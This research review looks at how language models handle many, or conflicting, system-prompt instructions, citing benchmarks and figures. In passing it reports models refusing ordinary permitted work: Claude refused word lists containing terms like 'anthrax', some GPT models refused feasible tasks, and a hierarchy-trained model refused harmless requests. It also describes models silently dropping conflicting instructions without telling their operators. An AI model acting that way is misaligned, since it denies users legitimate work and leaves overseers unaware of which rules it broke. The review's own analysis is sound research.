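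In the baseline, both requirements appeared in the user's message with neither given priority, and the results were averaged over both orders to remove the effect of order. All six models tended to write in lower case rather than capitals, to produce longer texts rather than texts of fewer than five sentences, and to leave out a keyword when one instruction required it and the other forbade it. The models differed on other pairs of instructions. When one instruction required at least 300 words and the other fewer than 50, the small Qwen model strongly favoured the short text and the small Llama model the long one.

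Geng and colleagues suggest that lower case wins because it is more common in training text. Whatever the cause, a model that tends to give longer answers may break the shop's one-sentence rule even if that rule comes first. If the company then changes its model, the other rule could win.

The main experiment put one requirement in the system message and the other in the user's message. Each model followed a single requirement 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, the models obeyed only the system message in 10 to 46 percent of replies on average. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, and GPT-4o was just below it. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The method is still useful because it shows that a model can follow a rule on its own and still drop it in a conflict.

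The experiments all used requirements that directly contradict each other on the same point, such as two different lengths for one text. Many conflicts in real prompts are between a general rule and a special case, as in the shop's prompt. The experiments didn't test these conflicts, and models may handle them better.

### How well written priorities work

Stating which instruction takes priority helps most when the model can tell exactly which instructions are meant. Geng and colleagues added a sentence telling models to follow one instruction over another when the two conflict. With this sentence in the system message, the share of replies that followed the favoured instruction rose from 20 to 44 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell from 47 to 37 percent for GPT-4o. When the researchers also labelled the two instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", the share rose to 77 percent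 for Claude and 71 percent for GPT-4o.

This suggests that the shop's precedence rule should use the exact section headings. A rule about "refusal rules" may have little effect if nothing in the prompt has that name. A prompt with headings already has most of what such labels require, though Geng and colleagues call the labels impractical in many real applications. Even with labels, the models got about a quarter of the conflicts wrong.

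Newer models still struggle when a prompt has many levels of priority. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each instruction a number and told the model to follow the lower-numbered one when two conflicted. Their 853 tasks had up to 12 levels of priority, with all the conflicting instructions in one message. In the programming tasks, the prompt contained 12 style rules, such as conflicting demands to indent with two spaces, four spaces or tabs.

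The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2 percent. Passing was much harder than settling one conflict because a reply had to satisfy every instruction that should have won, and in programming tasks the code also had to work. A programming task had six winning style rules on average, and a model that got each one right 92 percent of the time, independently, would get all six right only about 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 scored roughly that on the programming tasks when it reasoned at length. The researchers estimate from human checks of the benchmark that a score of at least about 80 percent is achievable.

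Models also did worse when prompts contained more conflicts. Zhang and colleagues compared prompts with six priority levels and no conflicts to prompts with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts, keeping the number of rules the model had to satisfy the same. Pass rates fell by between 7 points, for a small Qwen model, and 24 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 12-level prompts also contained more instructions in total, so conflict may not account for the whole decline.

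Models also reacted to details that should not have mattered. When the researchers reversed the numbering so that a higher number won, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on the programming tasks. In another test, they changed the numbers by up to three without changing the ranking. In five of the six models, 8 to 17 percent of the tasks then switched between pass and fail, though some of these switches may be ordinary variation between runs.

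Models generally did better when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 percent of the programming tasks with no reasoning and 60.9 percent at the highest setting. The Claude models did worse with low reasoning than with none. With reasoning off, they worked through the conflicts in the visible reply before writing any code, but at the low setting they stopped doing so. Their scores rose again at higher settings.

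Laddha and colleagues also tested numbered priorities and found that thinking helped all but the smallest Qwen models. Among replies that followed at least one instruction, the largest model kept to the priority order 95 percent of the time with thinking, up from 76 percent without it. If replies that followed no instruction count as failures, no model reached 95 percent, even with only two priority levels. A shop can therefore expect a clear precedence rule to settle most conflicts, but not all of them.

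### Why models rarely mention a conflict

A model resolves a conflict silently when it follows one of two conflicting instructions without telling anyone about the conflict. The main evidence on silent resolution comes from He and colleagues, who tested separately whether models could detect conflicts and whether they mentioned them.

The researchers started with 100 writing tasks, each with requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o added contradictory requirements, which human annotators corrected. For the detection test, the researchers asked 18 models whether an instruction contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, a measure that falls both when a model misses conflicts and when it raises false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3 and GPT-4o scored 84.9. Some of the smallest models did worse than random guessing.

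The second test collected 3,600 responses from six models, which were given instructions with one to six conflicts and asked only to do the task. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o replied without mentioning them 97.5 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about conflicts most often, but still in only 45 percent of cases. This included 36 percent in which it asked what the user wanted and 9 percent in which it explained the conflict and resolved it itself. The Claude models mentioned conflicts more often as the number increased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 32 percent with one or two conflicts to 64 percent with five or six.

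Other studies found that models acknowledged conflicts even less often. In *Control Illusion*, they did so in 0.1 to 20.3 percent of replies. Laddha and colleagues searched for typical phrases and found that at most 2.92 percent of replies flagged a conflict or hedged in any combination of model and mode. This method can miss unusual wording, but the true figure is unlikely to be high.

Mason's study of coding agents left open whether a model can detect a contradiction in its instructions, and these results help answer that question. The same models that find most conflicts when asked usually don't mention them during a task, so a model's failure to mention a conflict is weak evidence that it can't detect it.

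The likely explanation is that the two tests require different things. A model has to compare two requirements to say whether they conflict, but it can write an email without comparing them, because the most probable continuation of a request for an email is an email. Each requirement makes some words more likely, and the email follows whichever has the stronger influence. Training examples probably also contain many more requests followed by an answer than by a remark about contradictory instructions.

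Some training even encourages silence about conflicts. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer as if it had never seen an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. This makes sense when an attacker has planted the instruction in a web page. But the model also gets practice in dropping instructions without comment, and it might carry this habit over to ordinary conflicts, though nobody has tested this.

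A prompt can make models ask about conflicts, but it can also make them ask about conflicts that don't exist. When He and colleagues added an instruction to check for conflicts and ask for clarification, GPT-4o asked in 96 percent of tasks with one conflict, up from 1 percent. But it also asked about a conflict in 40 percent of the tasks that had none. The other three models in this test did so in 22 to 53 percent of those tasks.

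When instructions in a system prompt conflict, asking the user is often the wrong remedy. *ConInstruct* concerns conflicts in the user's own instructions, which the user can correct. The shop's customer, however, did not write the rules on refusals and tone, usually can't see them, and has no reason to care which one prevails. The shop does need to know, so it could have the model record conflicts in a log that its staff read, or have another model check the prompt before release, when a false alarm would take up a few minutes of an editor's time.

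### Variation between runs

A model that resolves conflicts silently also behaves less consistently. Models usually choose each token at random, weighted by its probability. If the model follows the shop's refusal rule with a probability of 75 percent, three in four customers will get a reason for the refusal and the rest will not, even if they all type the same words. Two customers with the same request will get different treatment 37.5 percent of the time.

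Testers can easily miss this. If somebody tries the request three times, all three replies will follow the same rule about 44 percent of the time, and the tester may conclude that the prompt works. No reply mentions a conflict, so the tester has no sign that another run could go differently. When the conflict does appear, it may look like random unreliability, and the company may reword the losing rule more strongly instead of looking for the rule that conflicts with it.

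A developer can reduce the randomness by having the model always pick the most probable token, so that identical requests mostly get identical replies. But customers phrase the same request in different ways, and when the model is about equally likely to follow either of the two rules, a small change in wording may change which one it follows.

The outcome can be hard to predict. Laddha and colleagues studied conflicts among three or five instructions from different sources. Using past results for the same sources in the same order, they could predict the winner in 44 to 70 percent of replies, depending on the model. Outcomes varied between scenarios as well as between runs, so these figures don't measure randomness alone. The researchers recommend testing each conflict on several scenarios and with several replies.

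### Does training on ranked instructions help?

Training seems to help models respect a ranking of instructions by source. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of lower-ranked instructions that it should follow and others that it should ignore. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including types that were not in the training data, though it also refused or ignored some harmless requests. OpenAI reports that a later set of training tasks, which gave models practice in ranking instructions by trust, improved several safety properties.

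Other evidence supports this. In *Control Illusion*, the two GPT-4o models followed the system message more often than the other four models, and when they acknowledged a conflict, they almost never followed the user's instruction. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, and those models protected the system message far better than the Qwen models did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training, because the models differ in other ways too.

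The same is true of OpenAI's evaluations of how well its models comply with the *Model Spec*. Compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The improvements included better adherence to the ranking of instructions, but the overall figures also cover matters such as tone and personality.

None of this tests whether the training helps with conflicts between instructions of equal rank. Wallace and colleagues define a conflict as one between a lower-ranked instruction and a higher-ranked one, and a task based on levels of trust has no correct answer when both instructions have the same level. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Bolliger and Jäger train models to follow a hierarchy with five levels, more than any earlier published method that they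 know of, but two sections of one system prompt would still share a level.

In their prompts, Zhang and colleagues told the model to follow the later of two instructions with the same number. They never tested this rule, because conflicting instructions in their tasks always had different numbers.

The best indirect evidence comes from gpt-oss when both instructions were in the system message. The first line won about 70 percent of the time, which is within the range of the Qwen models. Training gpt-oss to rank instructions by source may have taught it to favour the company over the user, but when two of the company's own instructions conflict, it seems to rely on order about as much as the other models do.

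## Do models follow each instruction less well as instructions are added?

A model can break its rules even when they don't contradict each other. The kitchenware shop could give its assistant twenty compatible rules and still find that most replies break at least one. This can happen even if the model follows each rule as well as it would follow that rule alone, so it doesn't show that adding rules makes the model follow each one less well.

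### Follow rate and all-rules rate

Researchers score lists of rules in two ways. The follow rate is the average share of the given instructions that a response satisfies. The all-rules rate is the share of responses that satisfy every instruction. Suppose a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. The follow rate is then p for any number of rules, while the all-rules rate is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For a model that follows each rule 96 percent of the time, the two measures soon come apart:

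| Number of rules | Follow rate | All-rules rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 96% | 82% |
| 10 | 96% | 66% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |
| 50 | 96% | 13% |

With twenty rules, more than half the replies contain a mistake, although the model is as reliable on each rule as before. A fall in the all-rules rate alone is therefore not evidence that rules interfere with each other. A fall in the follow rate is evidence of interference, but only if the added rules are no harder than the earlier ones. The average difficulty can also fall as the list grows, as in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which adds up to 155 easier rules to five harder ones.

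The formula also assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. For example, a model that refuses a task can break every rule at once. If a model follows each of twenty rules 96 percent of the time, the share of replies that follow all twenty could be as high as 96 percent, if one reply in 25 breaks every rule and the rest break none, or as low as 20 percent, if no reply breaks more than one. A company therefore needs both the per-rule rate and the all-rules rate to know how its assistant fails. Neither rate measures how serious a failure is, so a missing greeting counts the same as a refund that the assistant had no authority to promise.

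### Tests with twenty rules or fewer

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a text adventure from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots and added between one and twenty guardrails. Each required the model to output a specific text under a particular condition. They then sent user messages that met these conditions and checked the replies with a program. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. All five did reasonably well with a few guardrails, but their pass rates approached zero as more were added. The test contained no conflicting instructions, attacks or long conversations that could have explained the failures.

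The result matters to developers because real prompts contain many such rules. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 guardrails in the prompts they collected from two public sites. But the result does little to show whether rules interfere with each other. If passing a test requires following every guardrail, a model that follows each one 85 percent of the time will pass only 4 percent of the tests with twenty guardrails, even without interference.

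Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave ten models writing tasks with up to ten rules on matters such as length and punctuation, and programming tasks with up to six style rules. All the models did worse as the number of rules increased. In a broader review, *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gives the study's figures for GPT-4o. Its follow rate fell from 94 percent with one rule to 85 percent with ten, and its all-rules rate fell from 94 to 21 percent.

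If GPT-4o had kept its follow rate of 94 percent, it would have satisfied all ten rules 54 percent of the time. The larger number of rules therefore accounts for the drop in the all-rules rate from 94 to 54 percent, and the decline in the follow rate accounts for the further drop to 21 percent. The final rate is close to 0.85 to the power of ten, about 20 percent, so failures within a reply seem to have been roughly independent.

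The rules were not equally hard. Given one rule at a time, GPT-4o hit an exact number of characters 62 percent of the time and always avoided commas, so the average depends on which rules are in the set. Measuring the same rule alone and alongside others avoids this problem. In the study, when the only style rule was to limit lines of code to 79 characters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it in 97 percent of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 99 percent. With five other style rules, they followed it in 2 and 20 percent.

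The line-length rule clearly became harder to follow when combined with the other rules. Kutomanov points out that this may be due to the task rather than a limit of the model. The researchers had excluded rules that contradict each other, but the remaining ones still applied to the same text. A rule that calls for longer names or more comments, for instance, makes it harder to keep lines short. That would be a soft conflict between particular rules, and a longer list of unrelated rules might not have the same effect.

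A company can't test every combination of its rules, but Harada and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could predict performance from the number of rules alone. Its error was about 10 percent, even for combinations it had not been fitted to. About 500 test cases were enough for the writing tasks.

### Hundreds and thousands of keywords

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used much longer lists of much simpler rules. Their test, IFScale, asks a model to write a business report that includes a list of exact words, each counting as one rule. The lists ran from 10 to 500 words, with five different lists at each length. The researchers took the words from American companies' annual reports and balanced the lists for difficulty. The test can therefore measure how often models follow rules of about equal difficulty, which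 is necessary to detect interference.

All 20 models lost accuracy, and the best model included 68 percent of the words when given 500. The decline followed three patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason before they answer, were nearly perfect up to at least 150 words and then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined roughly linearly. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply at first, then levelled out between 7 and 15 percent. Reasoning improved accuracy but took time. For example, o4-mini needed 12 seconds for ten words and more than seven minutes for 250.

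Models also favoured words near the top of the list. When the list was short, errors were spread almost evenly. At around 150 to 200 words, the last third of the list had noticeably more errors than the first third. Beyond 300, the gap narrowed because the models were omitting words throughout the list. The previous section described a similar preference for the first of two conflicting lines in a system message. The IFScale words don't conflict, so models may follow a rule less reliably just because it comes later.

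The falling follow rate shows that the required words interfered with each other, but some of the decline may be due to lack of space in the report rather than the model's limited attention. With 500 required words, o3 wrote about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. The researchers also rejected replies that merely listed the words. Kutomanov objects that this makes the rules depend on each other, because each additional word has to fit into one sensible text with all the others.

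Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun of the test in May 2026. Arize, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI agents, first repeated the original test on three of the old models. Their scores were within 3 points of the published ones for short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000 words and kept lengthening the lists.

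GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words on lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but beyond that it often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

Arize summarises this as a roughly tenfold improvement in a year, from 200 or 300 rules to about 2,000. The improvement is very likely large, since the old models dropped up to half the words on a test that the new ones completed. The factor of ten is much less certain. The new models began to fail at anything from 750 to more than 9,000 words, so the factor depends on which of them is compared with the old ones. Arize also made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, spread over all the list lengths.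 Claude refused lists that happened to combine words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", so Arize removed suspicious words and tried again. Claude's curve leaves out the refusals that remained.

Arize concludes that long instruction files no longer need compressing and that the task now is to verify them, which it sells tools to do. It acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following other kinds of rules. A report that includes 99 percent of 5,000 required words still omits about 50, so it fails on the measure that requires every rule to be followed.

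### Half-lives for different kinds of rule

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), published three months after Arize's post, concluded that models do not reliably follow more than five or six rules at once. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote short texts under one to twelve rules. The rules came from 36 types, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a letter to avoid, words to include, or sentences whose first letters spell a word. A program filtered out combinations known to be impossible and checked every rule in the replies. The average difficulty of the rules, measured for each rule alone, did not vary significantly with the length of the list.

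The average follow rate was about 72 percent for a single rule, and each additional rule reduced it to 92.2 percent of its previous level. With eight rules, the average was 41 percent, and the models satisfied all eight in 5.7 percent of replies. GPT-5.5 did best, with a follow rate that fell from 98 percent with one rule to 80 percent with eight and 53 percent with twelve. The share of replies that satisfied every rule dropped below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

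Vasileva also examined whether particular rules tend to fail together. Across 601 pairs of rule types, the average correlation between failures was only 0.067. The few strong correlations had a mechanical cause, such as a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaking every rule that depends on that number. Vasileva concludes that the collapse comes from accumulation and does not require interference between rules, because the product of many numbers slightly below one approaches zero.

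That conclusion fits the gap between the two rates, but it doesn't explain why the follow rate falls. If GPT-5.5 had followed every rule as well as it followed a single one, its all-rules rate with seven rules would have been 89 percent, but it was below 50. Together, the rules made each other harder to follow, though no specific pair seems to be responsible.

How much harder a rule becomes to follow as others are added depends on its type. Vasileva gives each type a half-life, the smallest number of rules at which models follow that type less than half as often as when it is the only rule. Rules on the number of words or paragraphs had a half-life of about five. Models still followed rules that require certain words more than half as often with twelve rules, the longest list in the study. With eight or more rules, they followed a ban on a given word 89 percent as often as when it was the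 only rule.

In a near miss, such as writing 48 words instead of 50, the model has evidently taken in the rule but did not keep an exact count while writing. Vasileva found that compliance also tended to decline fastest for the instruction types with the most near misses. A possible explanation is that a word count requires the model to track the whole text as it grows, while a required word needs to appear only once and later text cannot undo it.

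The figures also reflect failures other than forgotten rules. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed some tasks that could be completed, and about half of those failures were refusals. Some models used up their output limit on reasoning before they finished answering. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model moved from tenth place to second. A refusal or an unfinished answer can break several rules at once, which lowers the follow rate.

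Simple remedies, each tested on three models, helped little. Asking the model to plan before writing had no consistent effect. Having it check and revise its own answer, or giving it five attempts and counting any success, raised the threshold by at most one or two rules. The five attempts produced about two-fifths of the gain expected if they were independent, because a model that fails a task tends to fail it again. A shop that reruns its assistant until a reply passes every check will often get the same mistake again.

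### Rules that cannot obstruct each other

In all the writing tests, the rules apply to the same text, so it is hard to tell whether a model does worse because the list is longer or because the rules together make the text harder to write. Kutomanov designed a task that avoids this problem. The model copies a text of random words while following a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Each position has only one correct word, no rule restricts what another requires, and all the rules are of the same kind.

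In the first measurement, published in October 2026, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle 18 or 19. Kutomanov calls this number the model's instruction capacity.

Later work soon undermined the figure. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed the published data and found that the model had also changed many words that no rule mentioned, which the scoring did not count. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) then separated the model's mistakes into losing its place in the text, carrying out a rule wrongly, and applying a rule to a word it doesn't cover. At most 16 percent of the failures in the first study were wrong replacements made while the model still had its place. In the rest, either the model had lost its place or the scoring had compared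 the wrong lines.

The follow-up in November tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, most of them lightweight versions such as GPT-4.1 mini. This time, capacity meant the number of rules at which a model makes half the replacements correctly. It ranged from 10 rules for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 36 for GPT-4o mini. In the first study, GPT-4o mini handled almost the same number at 95 percent correct, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Oddly, the oldest of the seven models also had the highest capacity. Capacity on this task probably doesn't predict well how closely a model follows a company's prompt.

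The direction of the results is more informative than the numbers. As the list grew, five of the seven models followed rules less accurately, even though the rules were alike and could not interfere with each other. The other two hardly changed within the range Kutomanov measured. All seven did worse on rules further down the list. This is the cleanest evidence that adding rules can make models follow the existing ones less well, but it comes from an artificial task and mostly from lightweight models.

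### Why the limits range from six rules to 5,000

| Study | Kind of rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Specific text under a condition | Pass rates near zero toward 20 rules |
| Harada and colleagues | Form of a text | GPT-4o: follow rate 85%, all-rules rate 21%, with 10 rules |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Required words | Best model: follow rate 68% with 500 rules |
| Arize | Required words | GPT-5.5: follow rate 99% with 5,000 rules |
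| Vasileva | 36 types, many on form and length | GPT-5.5: follow rate 53% with 12 rules |
| Kutomanov | Word replacement | Seven models: follow rate 50% with 10 to 36 rules |

GPT-5.5 produced both the best result in the table and one of the worse ones, so the kind of rule can explain the contrast but differences between models can't. Required words mostly don't interfere with each other until the text is too short to fit them all. Whether a model follows a rule on length or layout depends on everything it writes, including what it adds to satisfy other rules. Length rules are difficult to follow even on their own, as *LIFEBench* (2025) found across a range of tasks and languages. Lists that mix kinds of rules produce results between these extremes. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), for instance, follow rates fell from about 96 percent with one rule to between 20 and 60 percent with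 twenty, depending on the model.

Vasileva and Arize used different measures, which widens the gap between their results. Beyond roughly Vasileva's "five or six rules", even the best models follow every rule in fewer than half their replies. At six rules, GPT-5.5 still had a follow rate of 86 percent. Arize's thresholds are based on follow rates and would be far lower by the all-rules measure. Results also depend on who scores the replies. In Harada and colleagues' tests with ten rules, the all-rules rate was 66 percent when a language model scored the replies and 21 percent when a program did.

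Models have also changed, most visibly between the two keyword tests. The strongest models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were available by May 2026, so newer models may do better.

### From keywords to tone, refusals and tools

Arize expects its results to carry over to rules such as "if the user says X, do Y". The keyword tests show one ability that every long prompt requires, the ability to use one line among hundreds. If GPT-5.5 can find and use nearly all of 5,000 lines, it probably won't miss a company's rule just because the prompt contains a few hundred more.

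But a keyword rule applies to every reply and states exactly what to write. The shop's ban on unadvertised discounts applies only to some requests, and customers may ask for a discount without using the word. The model must first recognise such a request, and even then its training may favour a different answer. The guardrails that Mu and colleagues tested are closer to the discount ban, since each applied only under a certain condition, and models failed when given twenty of them. Those models are old, though, and none of these studies ran the same test on newer ones.

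Tone is more like length, because it concerns every sentence. My guess from Vasileva's half-lives is that a long list reduces compliance with a rule on tone more than with a required word, but Vasileva tested only rules that a program can check, which excludes tone. Rules on tools are different because they can concern the sequence of actions. The shop's assistant, for example, must look up an order before it mentions delivery, and the wording of its final reply won't show whether it did.

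Tests on single replies can even be misleading about long conversations. In Vasileva's study, a ban on a word was among the most durable rules. A 2026 study by Yeran Gamage, summarised by Kutomanov, instead followed an agent over a long conversation. The model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed 73 percent of the prohibitions in its system prompt at the fifth turn and only 33 percent at the sixteenth, while it carried out every required action throughout. Refusal rules are mostly prohibitions, so a shop that tests only opening messages could badly overestimate how well its model follows them.

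*AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions from real agent applications, including system prompts and user requests, which contain about 12 requirements each on average. The best model satisfied every requirement in fewer than 30 percent of cases, and success was close to zero when the instructions exceeded 6,000 words. The best model's result may be better than it sounds, because a model that follows each of 12 independent requirements 90 percent of the time would satisfy all of them in only 28 percent of cases.

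Kutomanov describes two other tests. For AdvancedIF, experts wrote 1,645 conversations, some with requirements in a system prompt, and up to 20 criteria for judging each. GPT-5 satisfied every criterion in about 78 percent of the conversations. SEQUOR, from 2026, takes rules from real conversations and keeps them in force for 50 turns. Compliance fell by more than 11 percent from the first turn to the last with one rule, and by more than 38 percent with several. Both tests use a language model as the judge. The SEQUOR judge wrongly rejected 11.5 percent of correct answers, which is about the size of the measured decline with one rule.

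AGENTIF and AdvancedIF also use each prompt with the number of rules it already has, rather than adding or removing rules. Prompts with more requirements usually differ in other ways too, such as subject or task difficulty, so these tests can't show how adding a rule affects whether a model follows the others. To find out whether a twentieth policy makes its assistant follow the first nineteen less often, a company would have to send the assistant the same customer requests several times with the new policy and several times without it, then compare how often it follows the other nineteen.

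## Is the loss due to length, to the number of rules or to conflict between them?

When the kitchenware shop adds a policy on gift cards, its prompt gets longer, the model has one more rule to follow, and the new rule may conflict with an old one. If the assistant then follows its other rules less often, any of these could be the reason. The shop could cut background text if the problem is length, drop some rules if there are too many, or rewrite the ones that conflict.

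For prompts of ordinary size, the evidence points more to the number of rules and conflict between them than to length. It doesn't show how much each contributes, because each experiment varied only one or two of the three causes, and the experiments used different tasks.

Researchers isolate the effect of length by adding text that contains no rules and keeping the task the same. The shop, for example, could paste in the story of its founding. They isolate the effect of the number of rules by keeping the length fixed and adding rules that can't conflict with each other. They isolate the effect of conflict by keeping both fixed and replacing one rule with an equally difficult one that conflicts with another.

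### Adding text without adding rules

The main evidence that length itself causes the loss is in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025). They put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question in short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B got worse at using facts it could still find. It could recite the facts and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percent.

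Essays can distract a model, so the researchers also tried blank spaces as filler. In another test, they hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the facts and the question as far apart as before. Accuracy fell in both tests. With 30,000 hidden tokens, the two small open-weight models lost between 8 and 50 points, depending on the task.

The scores of larger commercial models mostly fell less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and about 3 or fewer on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. A Claude model dropped to about 15 percent on four-option multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing, so it probably failed to answer in the expected form.

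In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that length was the cause. In Liu's main task, a model must find a number, such as the secret code of "the river", in a text. With visible filler such as random words, a small Qwen model found the code in at least 96 percent of trials, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu hid the same filler, accuracy dropped to about half. Hiding text leaves a long gap in the position numbers that the model uses to keep tokens in order. Models don't encounter such gaps in training, so the gap itself may have caused the drop.

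Blank spaces can also lower accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral filler lowered the Qwen model's accuracy from 59.1 to 57.5 percent, but spaces lowered it to 36.0 percent.

These results weaken the evidence from two of the three tests by Du and colleagues, but they don't rule out an effect of length. Liu's retrieval tests used models of at most three billion parameters, and finding a number is easier than reasoning with it. Liu also didn't test visible filler beyond 4,096 tokens on the multiple-choice questions.

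In Liu's task, a second statement that gave the river a different code caused errors. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97 to 100 percent of the time without such a statement and 25 to 52 percent of the time with at least one. Statements in the same format about other things reduced accuracy only slightly.

The way models distribute attention may explain this. A model gives each earlier token a score s, and the token's share of attention is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all tokens. Suppose the correct statement has a single score of 5, which adds e⁵, or about 148, to the sum. A thousand irrelevant tokens with scores of −3 add about 50 in total, so the correct statement keeps 75 percent of the attention. One rival statement with a score of 5 adds another 148 and reduces that share to 43 percent. In Liu's measurements, the correct statement's share of attention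 predicted errors far better than length did. However, Liu did not manipulate the attention, so it may not be the cause of the errors.

### Longer instructions

Neither study tested whether models follow rules, but two others come closer. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured how much worse models do at solving a problem when the prompt adds requirements for the answer. As a control, they reworded the original problem until it was as long as the version with requirements. The longer wording hardly lowered performance, so the drop came mainly from the requirements.

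McMillan (2026) ran the most realistic test of length, in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. McMillan gave Claude Code a CLAUDE.md file of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines, with a rule to start every new or changed function with a certain comment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in 60, 65, 68 and 64 percent of functions respectively, differences that were within the range of chance. Without the file, the agent never wrote the comment.

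The padding imitated real project files, so it probably contained other instructions as well as information. If so, neither more text nor more rules did measurable harm. But the experiment could have missed a small effect, since it had only a 70 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between file sizes. The rule was also very simple. And Claude Code has a long system prompt, so even the 25-line file was part of a long context.

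Compliance depended much more on the work itself, ranging from 45 percent on one coding task to 84 percent on another. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6 percent with each additional function in a session. McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis, and its shape differed between tasks, so it needs confirmation.

The distance between a rule and the reply may matter in long conversations too. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test in which users add requirements over as many as 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the rate at which they were followed by an average of 22 points. This lengthened the input but did not change the number of requirements or the conflicts between them, so part of the earlier loss must have come from how the requirements were spread through the conversation.

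### Adding items while controlling length

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, directly compared the effects of length and the number of items. They gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given one at a time. Success declined gradually at first, and at 2,000 items every model gave the right total less than 20 percent of the time.

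The researchers then added an irrelevant passage to each item, raising the average length per item from 136 to 326 tokens. Success stayed about the same for any given number of items. Across the experiments, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and at −0.37 with total length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

However, adding items would lower the success rate even if the items didn't affect each other, because an answer counted as correct only if the total was exactly right. The all-rules rate falls in much the same way as rules are added. The study therefore supports the number of items, rather than length, as the cause, but it doesn't show that models handle each item less well when there are more of them.

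An experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov also describes, is better evidence on that point. They gave models a stream of changing values for several names and asked for the latest value of each. With the length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100 percent with two names to below 5 percent with 46.

Items and names are data, though, while rules tell the model what to do. *Prompt Design at Scale* kept five rules in every prompt and increased the total from 10 to 160. By 80 rules, hardly any reply satisfied them all. The pattern was the same when counting only the five constant rules, so a change in the rules' average difficulty can't explain it. But all the rules applied to one short essay, so they could have interfered with each other. Only Kutomanov's word-replacement task excludes such interference and clearly isolates the effect of the number of rules.

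### Hard and soft conflicts

Whether two rules are in hard conflict depends only on the rules, but a soft conflict also depends on the model. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) gives the example of asking for at least 300 words without repeating any word, which is difficult but possible.

Elder and colleagues built a test called SCALEDIF to see what happens when the rules contain no hard conflicts. Each of its 538 questions has ten rules from 26 types, such as length limits, required keywords and bans on commas. A program filtered out incompatible combinations, such as a rule requiring three paragraphs and another limiting the text to fewer than 30 words.

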